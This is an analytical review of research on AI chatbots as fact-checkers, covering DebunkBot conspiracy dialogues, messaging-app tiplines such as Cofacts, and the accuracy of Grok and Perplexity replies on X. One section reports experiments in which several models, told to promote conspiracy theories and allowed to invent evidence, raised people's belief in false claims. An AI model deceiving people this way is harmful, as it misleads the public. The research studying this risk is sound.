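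Participants completed sessions at the start of the study and two and four weeks later. In each session, they judged whether four pairs of headlines and pictures were real or fake, then discussed them with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items alone. The chatbot used GPT-4o with a Google search and had instructions to persuade people of the correct answer. The fakes were AI-generated, so participants had to look for faults in a picture as well as doubtful claims.

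People were 21.3 points more accurate on average after talking to the chatbot. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the researchers had removed six of the 55 items, the ones the chatbot got wrong in testing. A persuasive chatbot would presumably have talked some people into the wrong answer on those six.

Worryingly, people were 15.3 points less accurate on the new items at the end of the week-four session than on those at the end of the first session. Almost all of the decline came from fake items, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed.

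MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the 15-point fall as a comparison with performance before the study, but the paper compares two tests that both came straight after using the chatbot. Accuracy at the start of each session, before the chatbot helped, is the better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, with a confidence interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. People clearly did not improve with practice, but the evidence that they lost skill between sessions is weak.

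The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI. Participants may have become bored by the third session or tired after up to nine rounds of conversation on each of four items, and Rani and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue could explain part of the drop. Such a group would have helped separate these effects from dependence on the chatbot.

Participants tended to detect fakes better after conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions, though they did slightly worse during those conversations. Danry told MIT News that this is a trade-off between speed and effort. However, the researchers examined many conversational habits on a small set of items, and this link was barely statistically significant, so it is a better reason to run another experiment than to redesign fact-checking bots. Users of a reply bot may also not want to answer questions.

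### Conversational tone

An answer's tone can also influence how much people trust it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 participants try what they were told was a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) gives the example of a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

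People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to conversation weakening the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement. If the same applies to fact-checks, a more conversational bot's errors would be more persuasive, as would its correct verdicts.

The researchers also randomly varied whether people could verify the answer. Some saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose whether to click one, and some had no such option. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who used a button, which nearly half did when it was optional.

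Those who clicked voluntarily may have been suspicious already, as with the people who opened ChatGPT's answers in the 2023 experiment. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but few platforms would want to require one. Because the assistant gave everyone false information, the experiment cannot show whether checking helps people tell true answers from false ones, or whether it might also make them more suspicious of correct answers. The study also covered a single exchange about health, so its results may not carry over to a political argument on a public thread, where people can see who asked the question and who is losing the argument.

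## Experiments with chatbots that argue against conspiracy beliefs

In the 2023 headline experiment, everyone read the same ChatGPT answers, but in a conversation a chatbot can respond to a person's own reasons for a belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Their participants believed conspiracy theories, which psychologists often treat as the standard example of beliefs that resist evidence. Conversations of about eight minutes lowered belief by roughly 20%. The researchers suggested several uses for their chatbot, now known as DebunkBot, including social media accounts that reply to people who share conspiracy content. Such replies would be public and much shorter than the conversations in the experiments.

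### The DebunkBot experiments

Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to believe it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each answer in one sentence, and participants rated their belief in that summary from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept the 2,190 Americans who had described an actual conspiracy theory and rated their belief at 50 or more.

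About 60% of participants then discussed the theory with the model, which had their rating, their reasons for believing the theory, and instructions to change their minds. The other 40%, the control group, talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs are better. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. Each conversation had three rounds, and the model's replies often ran to hundreds of words.

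In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. These are large effects for such a short conversation, but most people did not abandon their theory. In the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4), among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

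The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no significant return towards the original belief. About a third did not answer the two-month survey. Even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the average effect would still be about 11 points.

A professional fact-checker examined all 128 claims the model made in a set of example conversations covering the 11 main types of conspiracy theory, and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. However, many of the theories were old and well documented, which makes accuracy easier than it is with a new rumour.

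The experiments provide little evidence on whether the chatbot helps people tell true conspiracies from false ones, because nearly all the theories were false. Only 1.2% of participants named a true conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. The chatbot did not detectably lower their belief, but the interval for this estimate runs from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise.

### The 2026 correction

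In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. They reported that a corrected analysis gave results of similar size. In September 2026 they corrected the public dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. It covers 2,044 believers with complete data and still shows a fall in belief of about 20%. The more detailed figures above come from the original paper and may have changed slightly.

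Other experiments make it unlikely that the error produced the main result. Brendan Nyhan, who co-wrote the 2010 study of belief backfire, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result twice at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the method to 1,224 people and a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

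The method may also work on new theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. In *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, Uko (2026) reports that chatbots can counter conspiracy theories as they emerge.

### Why the conversations work

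The original conversations combined evidence, a friendly tone, a lot of text and a source that seemed neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed these features one at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people, to find out which of them mattered.

| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Original conversation | 10.9 |
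| Model informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI wants to change their mind | 9.1 |
| Model persuades without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Original conversation | 14.6 |
| One message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation on an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

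Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The model still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. When it was allowed to use facts, it could tell someone who doubted the moon landing that a horizontal rod held out the Apollo flag. This result fits the earlier finding that people often read ChatGPT's correct "false" verdicts and believed the headline anyway, since a verdict without facts gives a believer little reason to reconsider.

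The other features may still matter somewhat, because the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the full effect. It could easily have missed a feature responsible for a quarter of the effect.

The most useful result for reply bots is that a single message kept an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (range 58% to 101%). However, the model wrote that message after reading the person's theory and reasons, so it was still tailored to them.

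In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing tailoring in a study of 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Chatbot conversations about each person's own claim lowered belief more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. But the statement was shorter and lacked the model's evidence, so tailoring may not explain the difference. Tailoring the arguments to people's values worked about as well as tailoring the information. A fairer test would compare a tailored message with a standard one of equal length and quality about the same conspiracy theory.

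### Whether the AI label matters

People might be persuaded by a chatbot because they think it is impartial or knows more than they do. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people, telling some that they were talking to an AI tool and others to a human expert. An AI wrote the replies in both cases, and the fall in belief did not differ significantly between the two groups. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, even conclude that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI.

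When Costello and colleagues combined three experiments, they found that the chatbot's effect was 2.1 points larger for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. People with fairly low trust still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group.

A reputation for political bias may hurt a chatbot's persuasiveness more than the AI label does. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants who were led to see the model as biased were less likely to call it persuasive and less willing to repeat the exercise. DebunkBot had no political reputation to overcome, whereas users already divide by party over Grok's name.

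### Using the method to spread false claims

If chatbots persuade people mainly with facts, invented facts might work just as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

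The researchers first used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard GPT-4o misled people just as readily and had similar effects. In both experiments, participants thought the model argued better when it promoted the theory, so they evidently could not tell that much of its evidence was false.

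The researchers then told the standard model to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when promoting theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against them hardly changed. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it failed to do so, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. The remaining 4.6-point effect is a reason for caution about checks like the one on DebunkBot's 128 claims. A model can select true statements that support a false conclusion, so checking each sentence does not establish that the whole answer is sound.

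Results varied widely among newer models. When the researchers told them to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually did not follow the instruction to promote the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. A persuasive bot's effect therefore depends heavily on its maker's choices, which users usually cannot see.

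Two results are more reassuring. After the misleading conversations, a second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting point. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after talking to the model. Arguments against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory had much less effect on posting, even with the three models that had raised belief. People may be more careful about what they say in public than what they privately believe, although the participants didn't actually post anything.

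### A bot in a small online network

DebunkBot's users talked to it alone, but in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) placed a bot among other people. They recruited 1,265 participants around the 2024 US presidential election and ran live sessions of 10 to 28 people. In each of three rounds, participants rated their belief in a political statement on a five-point scale and gave a reason. They then saw three other responses and could change their rating. All three responses came from other participants in the control group, while one came from a bot in the treatment group.

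The bot used GPT-4o-mini. The researchers told it whether the statement was true, so it did not have to judge that itself. A separate program predicted each person's preferred news sources and style of argument. The bot then drew on a collection of over 70,000 news articles to write a message for that person. Participants did not have a conversation with the bot.

On a five-point scale, ratings moved 0.35 points towards the truth with the bot and 0.10 without it, a modest difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment did not include a bot with a standard message, so it cannot show whether personalisation helped. Afterwards, 51% of the treatment group said they had interacted with a bot, as did 22% of the control group, even though no one in the control group had.

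At the end of each round, participants chose three of six accounts to follow, and in the treatment group one of the six was always the bot. About 70% of that group followed it at least once, with no significant differences between demographic groups. Its followers tended to be people whose beliefs had already moved towards the truth. More than half of them, about 38% of the treatment group, kept following it for all three rounds.

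Random choices would include the bot half the time, so this doesn't show that it was popular. The published percentages imply that people followed it in between 49% and 60% of rounds. A minority therefore followed it consistently, while 30% of people never followed it.

Proma and colleagues also report that people in the treatment group followed humans with more accurate beliefs. On a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4 (least accurate), these humans averaged 1.55, compared with 2.02 in the control group. To make the groups comparable, the researchers left out the most accurate account each person followed. For people who followed the bot, that account was the bot, so their most accurate human was still counted, while the control group's was not. The averages would therefore differ even if both groups had chosen people in the same way, so this result is much weaker evidence than the change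 in belief.

### From a private conversation to a public thread

The single-message test and the network experiment show that a bot can change beliefs without a long conversation. A public reply differs from both in several ways, most simply in length. In the "short" DebunkBot conversations, the model still wrote 588 words, or about 200 per message. A tweet in 2020 was limited to 280 characters, roughly 50 words. That leaves room for one good piece of evidence and a link, and these experiments did not test whether that is enough.

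A reply bot also has less information about the person it is answering. DebunkBot's users explained what convinced them before it responded, whereas someone who shares a link may give no reason. A reply that addresses the poster's reasons may also not address the reasons bystanders have for believing the claim. That may matter little for a popular theory that most believers support with the same few arguments.

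The larger difference is probably attention. Participants had agreed to take part in a paid study and read what the model wrote. Costello and colleagues think it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. The single message lowered belief by about 10 points more than an unrelated conversation did. Twitter users ignored 73% of one another's corrections. If posters ignored the same share of a bot's replies, and the other replies worked as well as the single message did, posters' belief would fall by about 3 points on average.

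An audience could reduce this further. Presenting the conversation as a debate did no detectable harm, so disagreement alone need not make people defensive. But that debate was private, and the participant had no public post to defend. The network experiment did show people each other's answers, but the bot did not single anyone out for having shared something false. Public correction could therefore still embarrass people, as Rand suggests, even if the bot had much better arguments.

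All of these experiments used recruited participants, and Proma and colleagues call for tests on real platforms. The 2020 Twitter experiment ran on a live platform, but it used standard replies, not the detailed, tailored evidence that DebunkBot provides. A closer test would randomly assign posts to receive a tailored reply, a standard correction or a harmless comment, then measure belief among posters and bystanders.

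## Fact-checking bots in messaging apps

Private chats on WhatsApp or LINE have no public thread where a stranger's bot could reply to a false message, and no platform note can appear there. WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption also prevents anyone outside a chat from reading it, so fact-checkers depend largely on users to forward rumours to them. They have set up accounts, often called tiplines, where people can send anything they doubt. Many tipline bots search for an answer that a person has already written rather than assessing the claim themselves, so they work well for old rumours but not for new ones.

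### How Cofacts works

Cofacts is a volunteer project in Taiwan, where the messaging app LINE has 22 million users in a population of 23.4 million, according to bpb's *A helpful bot*. The project grew out of g0v, a community of volunteers who build technology for public use. A user forwards a doubtful LINE message to the Cofacts chatbot, which searches a database of earlier messages. If it finds a similar message that has an answer, it returns that answer. If not, the user can add the message to a public queue, where a volunteer may answer it later.

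Anyone can register as a Cofacts volunteer, and Cofacts does not check volunteers' expertise (Chen, 2026, *Exploring digital solidarity economy in false information management*). Cofacts encourages volunteers to cite sources but does not require it. Several people can answer the same message, even with opposite verdicts, and other users vote on the answers.

LINE has run a similar service since 2019. Its official account searches fact-checks by Cofacts and professional organisations, and if a message has no match, users can send it to one of these groups.

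### Matching a message to a stored answer

People shorten, translate and add to messages as they pass them on, so a bot that looked only for exact copies would miss many of them. Matching programs score how similar two messages are and accept any pair above a threshold. In *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms*, Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2021) used a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they are in different languages. They counted two texts as a match if their similarity was at least 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. For images, they used a program that reduces each picture to a short code, which barely changes when someone resizes the picture or saves it in another format.

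A strict similarity threshold misses reworded versions of a claim, while a loose one sends people accurate fact-checks of the wrong claim. Two messages that differ only in a date or the word "not" may score as nearly identical. Zhao and Naaman (2023), in *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds*, tested a method that compares the characters in Chinese texts. Of 100 pairs with high similarity scores, 98 were about the same claim, but so were 37 of 100 pairs with low scores.

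Cofacts seems to have missed a match between two versions of the same claim. In late 2025, people asked whether LINE would soon cut the time users in Taiwan have to withdraw a sent message from 24 hours to one. One Cofacts page shows the claim in a screenshot of a news story, and a volunteer has marked it as true and cited a source. Another page has the claim as text, but no volunteer has answered it.

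A large language model can write a new answer to either version, but it may get the claim wrong and may answer the next person differently. A stored answer is the same for everyone, and volunteers can correct it once for all later users, but it can go out of date. Zhao and Naaman found that volunteers and professionals had given opposite verdicts on a haze warning, each correct when written, because they checked it at different times.

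### How far these services use language models

Cofacts uses an LLM to comment on messages that volunteers have not answered. For the text version of the LINE claim, it advised readers to check the source, the date and whether the policy existed, but gave no verdict. Withholding a verdict avoids giving a wrong one, but here the advice encouraged doubt about a true claim. Chen reports that a more ambitious tool, cofacts.ai, is being discussed and developed.

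Other fact-checkers use LLMs to present verdicts that people have already reached. *【Global Fact 11】生成式AI助力 打造更強查證聊天機器人* (何, 2024), a report for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, describes Fátima 3.0, a chatbot from the Brazilian organisation Aos Fatos that turns its published fact-checks into conversational answers. Nearly 50 organisations had backed a proposal for a shared "super chatbot" based on their fact-checks. Such a bot does not have to investigate the claim, but it can still misstate a fact-check or choose the wrong one. Like Cofacts, it has no fact-check to draw on when a rumour is new.

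### Speed, accuracy and coverage

Zhao and Naaman compared Cofacts with two professional sites, MyGoPen and the Taiwan FactCheck Center, using data up to 2021. They paired Cofacts messages with professional articles that seemed to cover the same claim and appeared within 45 days. Cofacts volunteers answered first in 754 of the 879 cases where no professional article existed at the time of the request. When response times were counted in whole days, volunteers were faster in 618 cases, professionals were faster in 65, and 196 were ties.

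This comparison favours Cofacts because it leaves out 897 pairs in which professionals had published before anyone asked Cofacts. With those pairs included, volunteers were first in only about 42%. Volunteers also relied on the earlier articles, linking directly to one of the two sites in 454 of the 897 pairs. The median answer took 17 minutes when a professional article already existed and about 12 hours longer when professionals never covered the claim.

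Volunteers and professionals agreed on 98.8% of the 321 claims that the volunteers judged first. The professionals rated 309 of those claims false, so a bot that called everything false would have agreed with them 96% of the time. But the volunteers also correctly identified all 12 true claims, and the four disagreements were mostly about details or labels.

The accuracy figure covers only claims that professionals also checked and could clearly call true or false. Answers matched to a professional fact-check, including those used to compare speed, made up 2.4% of all Cofacts answers, although the matching method missed some pairs. About 10% of answers on COVID-19 had a professional match, compared with under 2% of those on political parties. Volunteers seem to cover many everyday claims that professionals skip, but the study could not test their accuracy on those claims.

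Cofacts also depends on very few people. One account had written about 48% of all answers, and eight others another third. More recently, according to Chen, about 210 people a week sent 250 new messages, and only 12 volunteers answered them. Those senders are roughly one in every 100,000 LINE users, although the count may leave out people who received a stored answer.

### WhatsApp tiplines in India

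Kazemi and colleagues studied a WhatsApp tipline that the Indian company PROTO ran around the 2019 general election. The tipline received 157,995 messages in four months. Three of the five researchers worked for Meedan, the non-profit that made the tipline's software, though they chose their own questions and methods.

The researchers compared the tipline with more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups that discussed politics, to see whether people were sending in the most popular rumours. The tipline had received 67% of the images that appeared at least 100 times in those groups, and 23% of the texts that appeared more than 100 times. Published Indian fact-checks matched only 12 (10%) of 119 clusters of similar texts that were this popular. A bot that searched only those fact-checks would therefore have had no answer to most of the popular texts.

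Among items that appeared in both the tipline and the public groups, 39% of image shares and 32% of text shares in the groups came after someone had sent the item to the tipline. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that phones could compare incoming images with a list of known false ones, which would not require the company to read anyone's messages. The percentages are an upper limit on the shares this could prevent, because reaching them would require fact-checkers to judge each item the moment it arrived and everyone to stop sharing it then. They also include shares of true items.

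In practice, checking takes much longer. In *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, Shahi and Hale (2025) examined 580 text messages that 451 people sent to tiplines during state elections. The tiplines returned existing fact-checks at once, but new ones took about three days on average. In the 2019 data, half of the requests about a claim arrived within about five hours. Most people who ask about a new rumour probably have to wait, and some will have forwarded it before they get an answer.

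Many messages never get a verdict. In the 2021 data, 384 of the 580 messages (66%) fell into categories such as "inconclusive", "out of scope" or "please send more". Some senders had misunderstood the service. One, for example, asked for the capital of India. Of the 196 messages that got a verdict, 58 were true, so confirming true messages matters here too.

### What happens after someone asks

None of these studies shows whether an answer changed the mind of the person who asked. Researchers can count the messages that reach a tipline, but they cannot see how many people read the rumour in private chats, whether the sender passed the correction on, or whether the rumour then spread more slowly. Kazemi and colleagues had only anonymous identifiers for users, so they could not say what sort of people used the tipline. Public groups may not reflect what circulates in private chats, since only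 a quarter of the distinct images sent to the tipline matched anything in the groups.

Experiments with recruited users can measure more, but their participants were not seeking a fact-check. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested a scripted fact-checking chatbot in three countries, including Singapore and the United States. The chatbot had an advantage in the first round of the study. Self-reported sharing changed in the other two countries but not in the United States, where the study took place during a national election. Some participants found the bot slow or repetitive, and one asked why replies took two minutes. People who message a tipline may be more or less patient than these participants, since they want an answer but are not paid to wait for it.

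### Fact-checks that people did not request

A messaging bot can also send fact-checks to people who have not asked about a particular claim. *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2022) tested this approach in an experiment with a Facebook Messenger chatbot. The bot showed users true and false posts about COVID-19 and asked which they would share. Some users saw fact-check labels on the false posts.

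In the main stage, with 10,531 people, the labels lowered the intention to share false posts by 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a 2.8-point fall to a 1.6-point rise), so any benefit was small. A prompt to consider accuracy worked better. It lowered intended sharing of false posts from 46.6% by 2.3 points and had no detectable effect on true posts. The researchers did not measure belief, so the labels may have persuaded some people that a post was false even though they still wanted to share it.

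Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2025) tested a longer programme in South Africa. For six months, the fact-checking organisation Africa Check sent people three fact-checks every two weeks over WhatsApp, either as a short text with links or as a podcast of four to eight minutes. A control group received none. Most recipients could also earn money by correctly answering monthly quizzes about the fact-checks, while the rest had quizzes about popular culture. The researchers enrolled 8,947 people and surveyed 4,543 of them at the end.

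People who received the fact-check quizzes became slightly better at telling true stories from false ones, even though Africa Check had not covered any of the stories in the test. The gain was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 52nd. It came mainly from greater doubt about false stories, with no clear change for true ones. The test used only four stories, and the researchers counted only improvements as evidence for their prediction, which made statistical significance easier to reach. Scepticism about well-known conspiracy theories rose by 0.11 standard deviations.

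People without a financial reason to pay attention improved little, which is discouraging for a free service. Recipients opened only about 11% of the links in the text messages, but they could learn each verdict from the message itself. The short texts worked at least as well as the podcasts, and people who received the texts also reported sharing less of what they saw on social media. The programme did not detectably change how often people tried to verify information or how much news they got from social media.

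These gains differ from what people want when they message a tipline, which is to know about one claim, perhaps before forwarding it. Regular fact-checks may cover rumours the recipient never sees, so much of their value is in teaching people what to doubt. The South African results suggest that they can do this a little, but the much smaller chatbot study at the MIT Media Lab found no lasting improvement in skill.

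### Bots in family chats

Some bots work inside a group chat, where people who would never consult a tipline can see their answers. Auntie Meiyu is a LINE bot that scans a group's messages and posts only when it finds something questionable. It searches the Cofacts database and posts the closest entry if that entry and the message are about 80% alike, according to a volunteer's reply on Cofacts to a message about the bot (*如果有不實的訊息,可以加入美玉姨,他可以分析是真的或假的*). A bot that matches only the wording would presumably also respond to someone who pasted a rumour to warn the others.

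Splice, a media news site, reports that young Taiwanese often find it awkward to correct older relatives who forward false messages. A bot spares them the task, but the relative is still corrected in front of the family. If embarrassment explains why the corrected Twitter users went on to share worse material, a bot's corrections could be an even more sensitive matter in a family chat. But people may mind less when the correction comes from a machine that treats everyone in the group alike.

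Some people distrust the bot itself. Cofacts' *DPP監控人民的國家機器(伎倆)* records a rumour that Taiwan's ruling party had planted Auntie Meiyu in LINE groups to spy on them. The bot's developer replied that only group members can add it, that they can remove it, and that it keeps no record of their messages. One rumour does not show how common such distrust is. The bot does have to process what people write to find false claims, and although its code is public, most users could not confirm that the bot in their chat runs that code. A bot that people consult privately receives only what they choose to send, but the person who asked then has to decide whether to share the answer with the family.

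## How accurate Grok and Perplexity are on X and whether their replies change beliefs

The replies users request from bots on X are public, unlike a tipline's answers, so researchers can collect them in bulk. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) is the first large study of fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity. The bots agreed with professional fact-checkers a little over half the time, not far below the rate of about 60% at which the fact-checkers agreed with one another. In a survey experiment, the bots' answers improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies.

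The exact figures differ between versions of the paper by Renault and colleagues, which was first released in December 2025 and revised in February 2026. The latest version, from September 2026, is retitled *Fact-checking using AI* and adds two authors, Lin and Pennycook. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report its main figures alongside their own study of requests to Grok.

| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
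|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking requests | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts judged by professional fact-checkers | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with one another | 64.0% | 59.3% |

### Who asks the bots

Renault and colleagues collected all English-language posts that tagged Grok or Perplexity from February to September 2025 and identified those that asked for a fact-check. The most common wording, "@grok is this true", accounted for 447,083 requests in an early count, according to the news site Indicator. Fact-checking requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies about 22 million interactions. The requests were mainly about politics, economics and current events.

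Some of the requests were jokes, and the September version excludes about 5% of answers as humorous. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify requests from early 2026, and it labeled 24.4% of them as rhetorical or containing no question. Some users tag Grok only to mock the poster. The two percentages measure different things, but the number of people who wanted a verdict could be well below 1.5 million.

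Demand seems to have held up since then. Wack and Warren's random sample of one in ten requests contained 47,899 from January and February 2026, which implies about 240,000 a month. That is more than the roughly 194,000 a month in the September count, even though that count covered both bots and Wack and Warren searched for only four phrases and only for Grok.

Users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Rand put the difference at 59% for Grok and 16% for Perplexity. Party labels are estimates because X doesn't record its users' party. These figures do not explain the preference. Republicans may trust Grok more because Elon Musk owns it, or people who use X's built-in bot may differ from those who seek out another company's.

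Renault and colleagues also found that people proposed far fewer Community Notes after Grok arrived in March 2025. They suggest that the bots may be replacing notes rather than adding to them, but say their data do not show that Grok caused the fall. In another working paper, described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's arrival to project how much people would have used Community Notes without it. The numbers of notes, ratings, contributors and requests for notes all fell below the projection over the next three months. Three months is a short period from which to project a trend, though, and any other changes on X that spring would also affect the result.

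### How often the bots agree

Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false. On the remaining third, at least one presumably gave a mixed or uncertain answer.

Grok and Perplexity flatly contradicted each other on 13.6% of these posts. If they were judging the same claim each time, at least one of them was wrong, so their average error rate on these posts was at least 6.8%. It could be much higher, because two bots that rely on the same misleading web page will agree on the wrong answer.

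Wack and Warren found agreement that looks much higher when they asked Perplexity's Sonar model about posts on which Grok had already given a verdict. Sonar agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These percentages exclude Grok's mixed verdicts and any post that Sonar could not resolve. If Renault and colleagues had also excluded every post with a mixed verdict, their agreement figure would have been at most 79% (52.6 out of 66.2). Most of the difference between the two studies therefore comes from how they counted, not from improvement in the bots.

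Sonar gave a definite verdict on 167 of the posts that Grok had rated mixed, and it rated 100 of them accurate. If Sonar was right, Grok often hedged about posts that were true. ChatGPT also hedged about true headlines in the 2023 experiment, although Grok confirms claims much more often. When Grok gave a definite verdict on a post in Wack and Warren's sample, it rated the post true 51.4% of the time.

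The February version found that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with one another. In the September version, three hired professionals sorted 188 posts into three verdict categories, and the gap between Grok's agreement rate and the fact-checkers' shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4. Grok's rate rose by only 3.4 points. The gapshrank further because the fact-checkers agreed with one another less often on the larger set of posts.

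With 188 posts, chance can easily move such a percentage by about 7 points in either direction, so a gap of 1.4 points is too small to show whether Grok is worse than a fact-checker or equally good. Wack and Warren attribute the 57.9% to Grok-3 but don't say whether the verdicts came from its public replies or from the model behind them, and the two can give different answers.

### What agreement reveals about accuracy

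Some of the 42% of cases in which Grok disagrees with fact-checkers must be the fact-checkers' errors, so 42% is not Grok's error rate. A simple model gives an idea of how many. Suppose each fact-checker is right with probability *p*, makes mistakes independently of the others, and is equally likely to choose either of the two wrong verdicts. Two fact-checkers then agree if both are right (probability *p*²) or if both make the same mistake (probability (1 − *p*)²/2). For them to agree 59.3% of the time, *p* must be about 0.75.

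Under the same assumptions, Grok would be right about 73% of the time. Even a bot that was always right would agree with a given fact-checker only 75% of the time, because the fact-checker would be wrong in the other cases. Grok's 57.9% agreement rate should therefore be compared with 75% rather than 100%.

The assumptions are doubtful, however. Fact-checkers consult many of the same sources, and a bot that searches the web may find them too, so they may all share mistakes. Shared mistakes raise agreement without making anyone more accurate. But two fact-checkers may also understand a post in the same way and still disagree about whether to call it false or mixed. This is much less serious than disagreeing about the facts, but a simple agreement rate counts both equally. It would be more useful to know how often Grok called a post true when all three fact-checkers called it false, and the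 reverse.

Grok replies in sentences, so researchers also have to decide what its verdict was before judging the post. Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 replies by whether Grok called the post true, called it false, gave a mixed verdict or declined to give one, and they chose the same category for 84. When both took the reply as a definite true or false, they agreed 99% of the time. Nearly all the disagreement was over whether a verdict was definite or mixed, which readers on X may also find hard to tell.

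Another standard for judging accuracy is Community Notes, which people with opposing views have approved. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that Grok and Perplexity agreed with most notes that called a post misleading, but rated 21 to 28% of those posts true. Some of these verdicts may be compatible with the notes. Wack and Warren examined displayed notes on posts that Grok had called true and found that 37.4% did not dispute the central claim, but addressed its framing, missing context, outdated information or lesser details. For example, a genuine but old photograph could correctly receive both a "true" from Grok and a note, but a reader who saw only Grok's answer would still be misled.

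The choice of verdict categories also affects the score. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each model had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had chosen, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models did poorly, though they did better when given selected evidence. But a second human fact-checker would presumably also have missed many of the exact ratings, so it is hard to judge the models' results without a comparison between human fact-checkers like the one Renault and colleagues made.

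### The same model on X and through its programming interface

In the February version, Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often when the researchers used its application programming interface (API), which lets developers send text directly to a model, than when they used it on X. Through the API, its rate of agreement with fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the rate at which fact-checkers agreed with each other. Grok's lower score on X may therefore be due more to how X uses the model than to the model itself.

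One likely reason is that users on X often ask vaguer questions than researchers do. A user often writes only "is this true?" beneath a post that may contain several claims, a joke and a video, so the bot has to work out which claim to check. A researcher using the API can ask about one claim and require a verdict from a fixed list. The bot on X also has to write a short reply that fits the conversation, which may make its verdict less clear.

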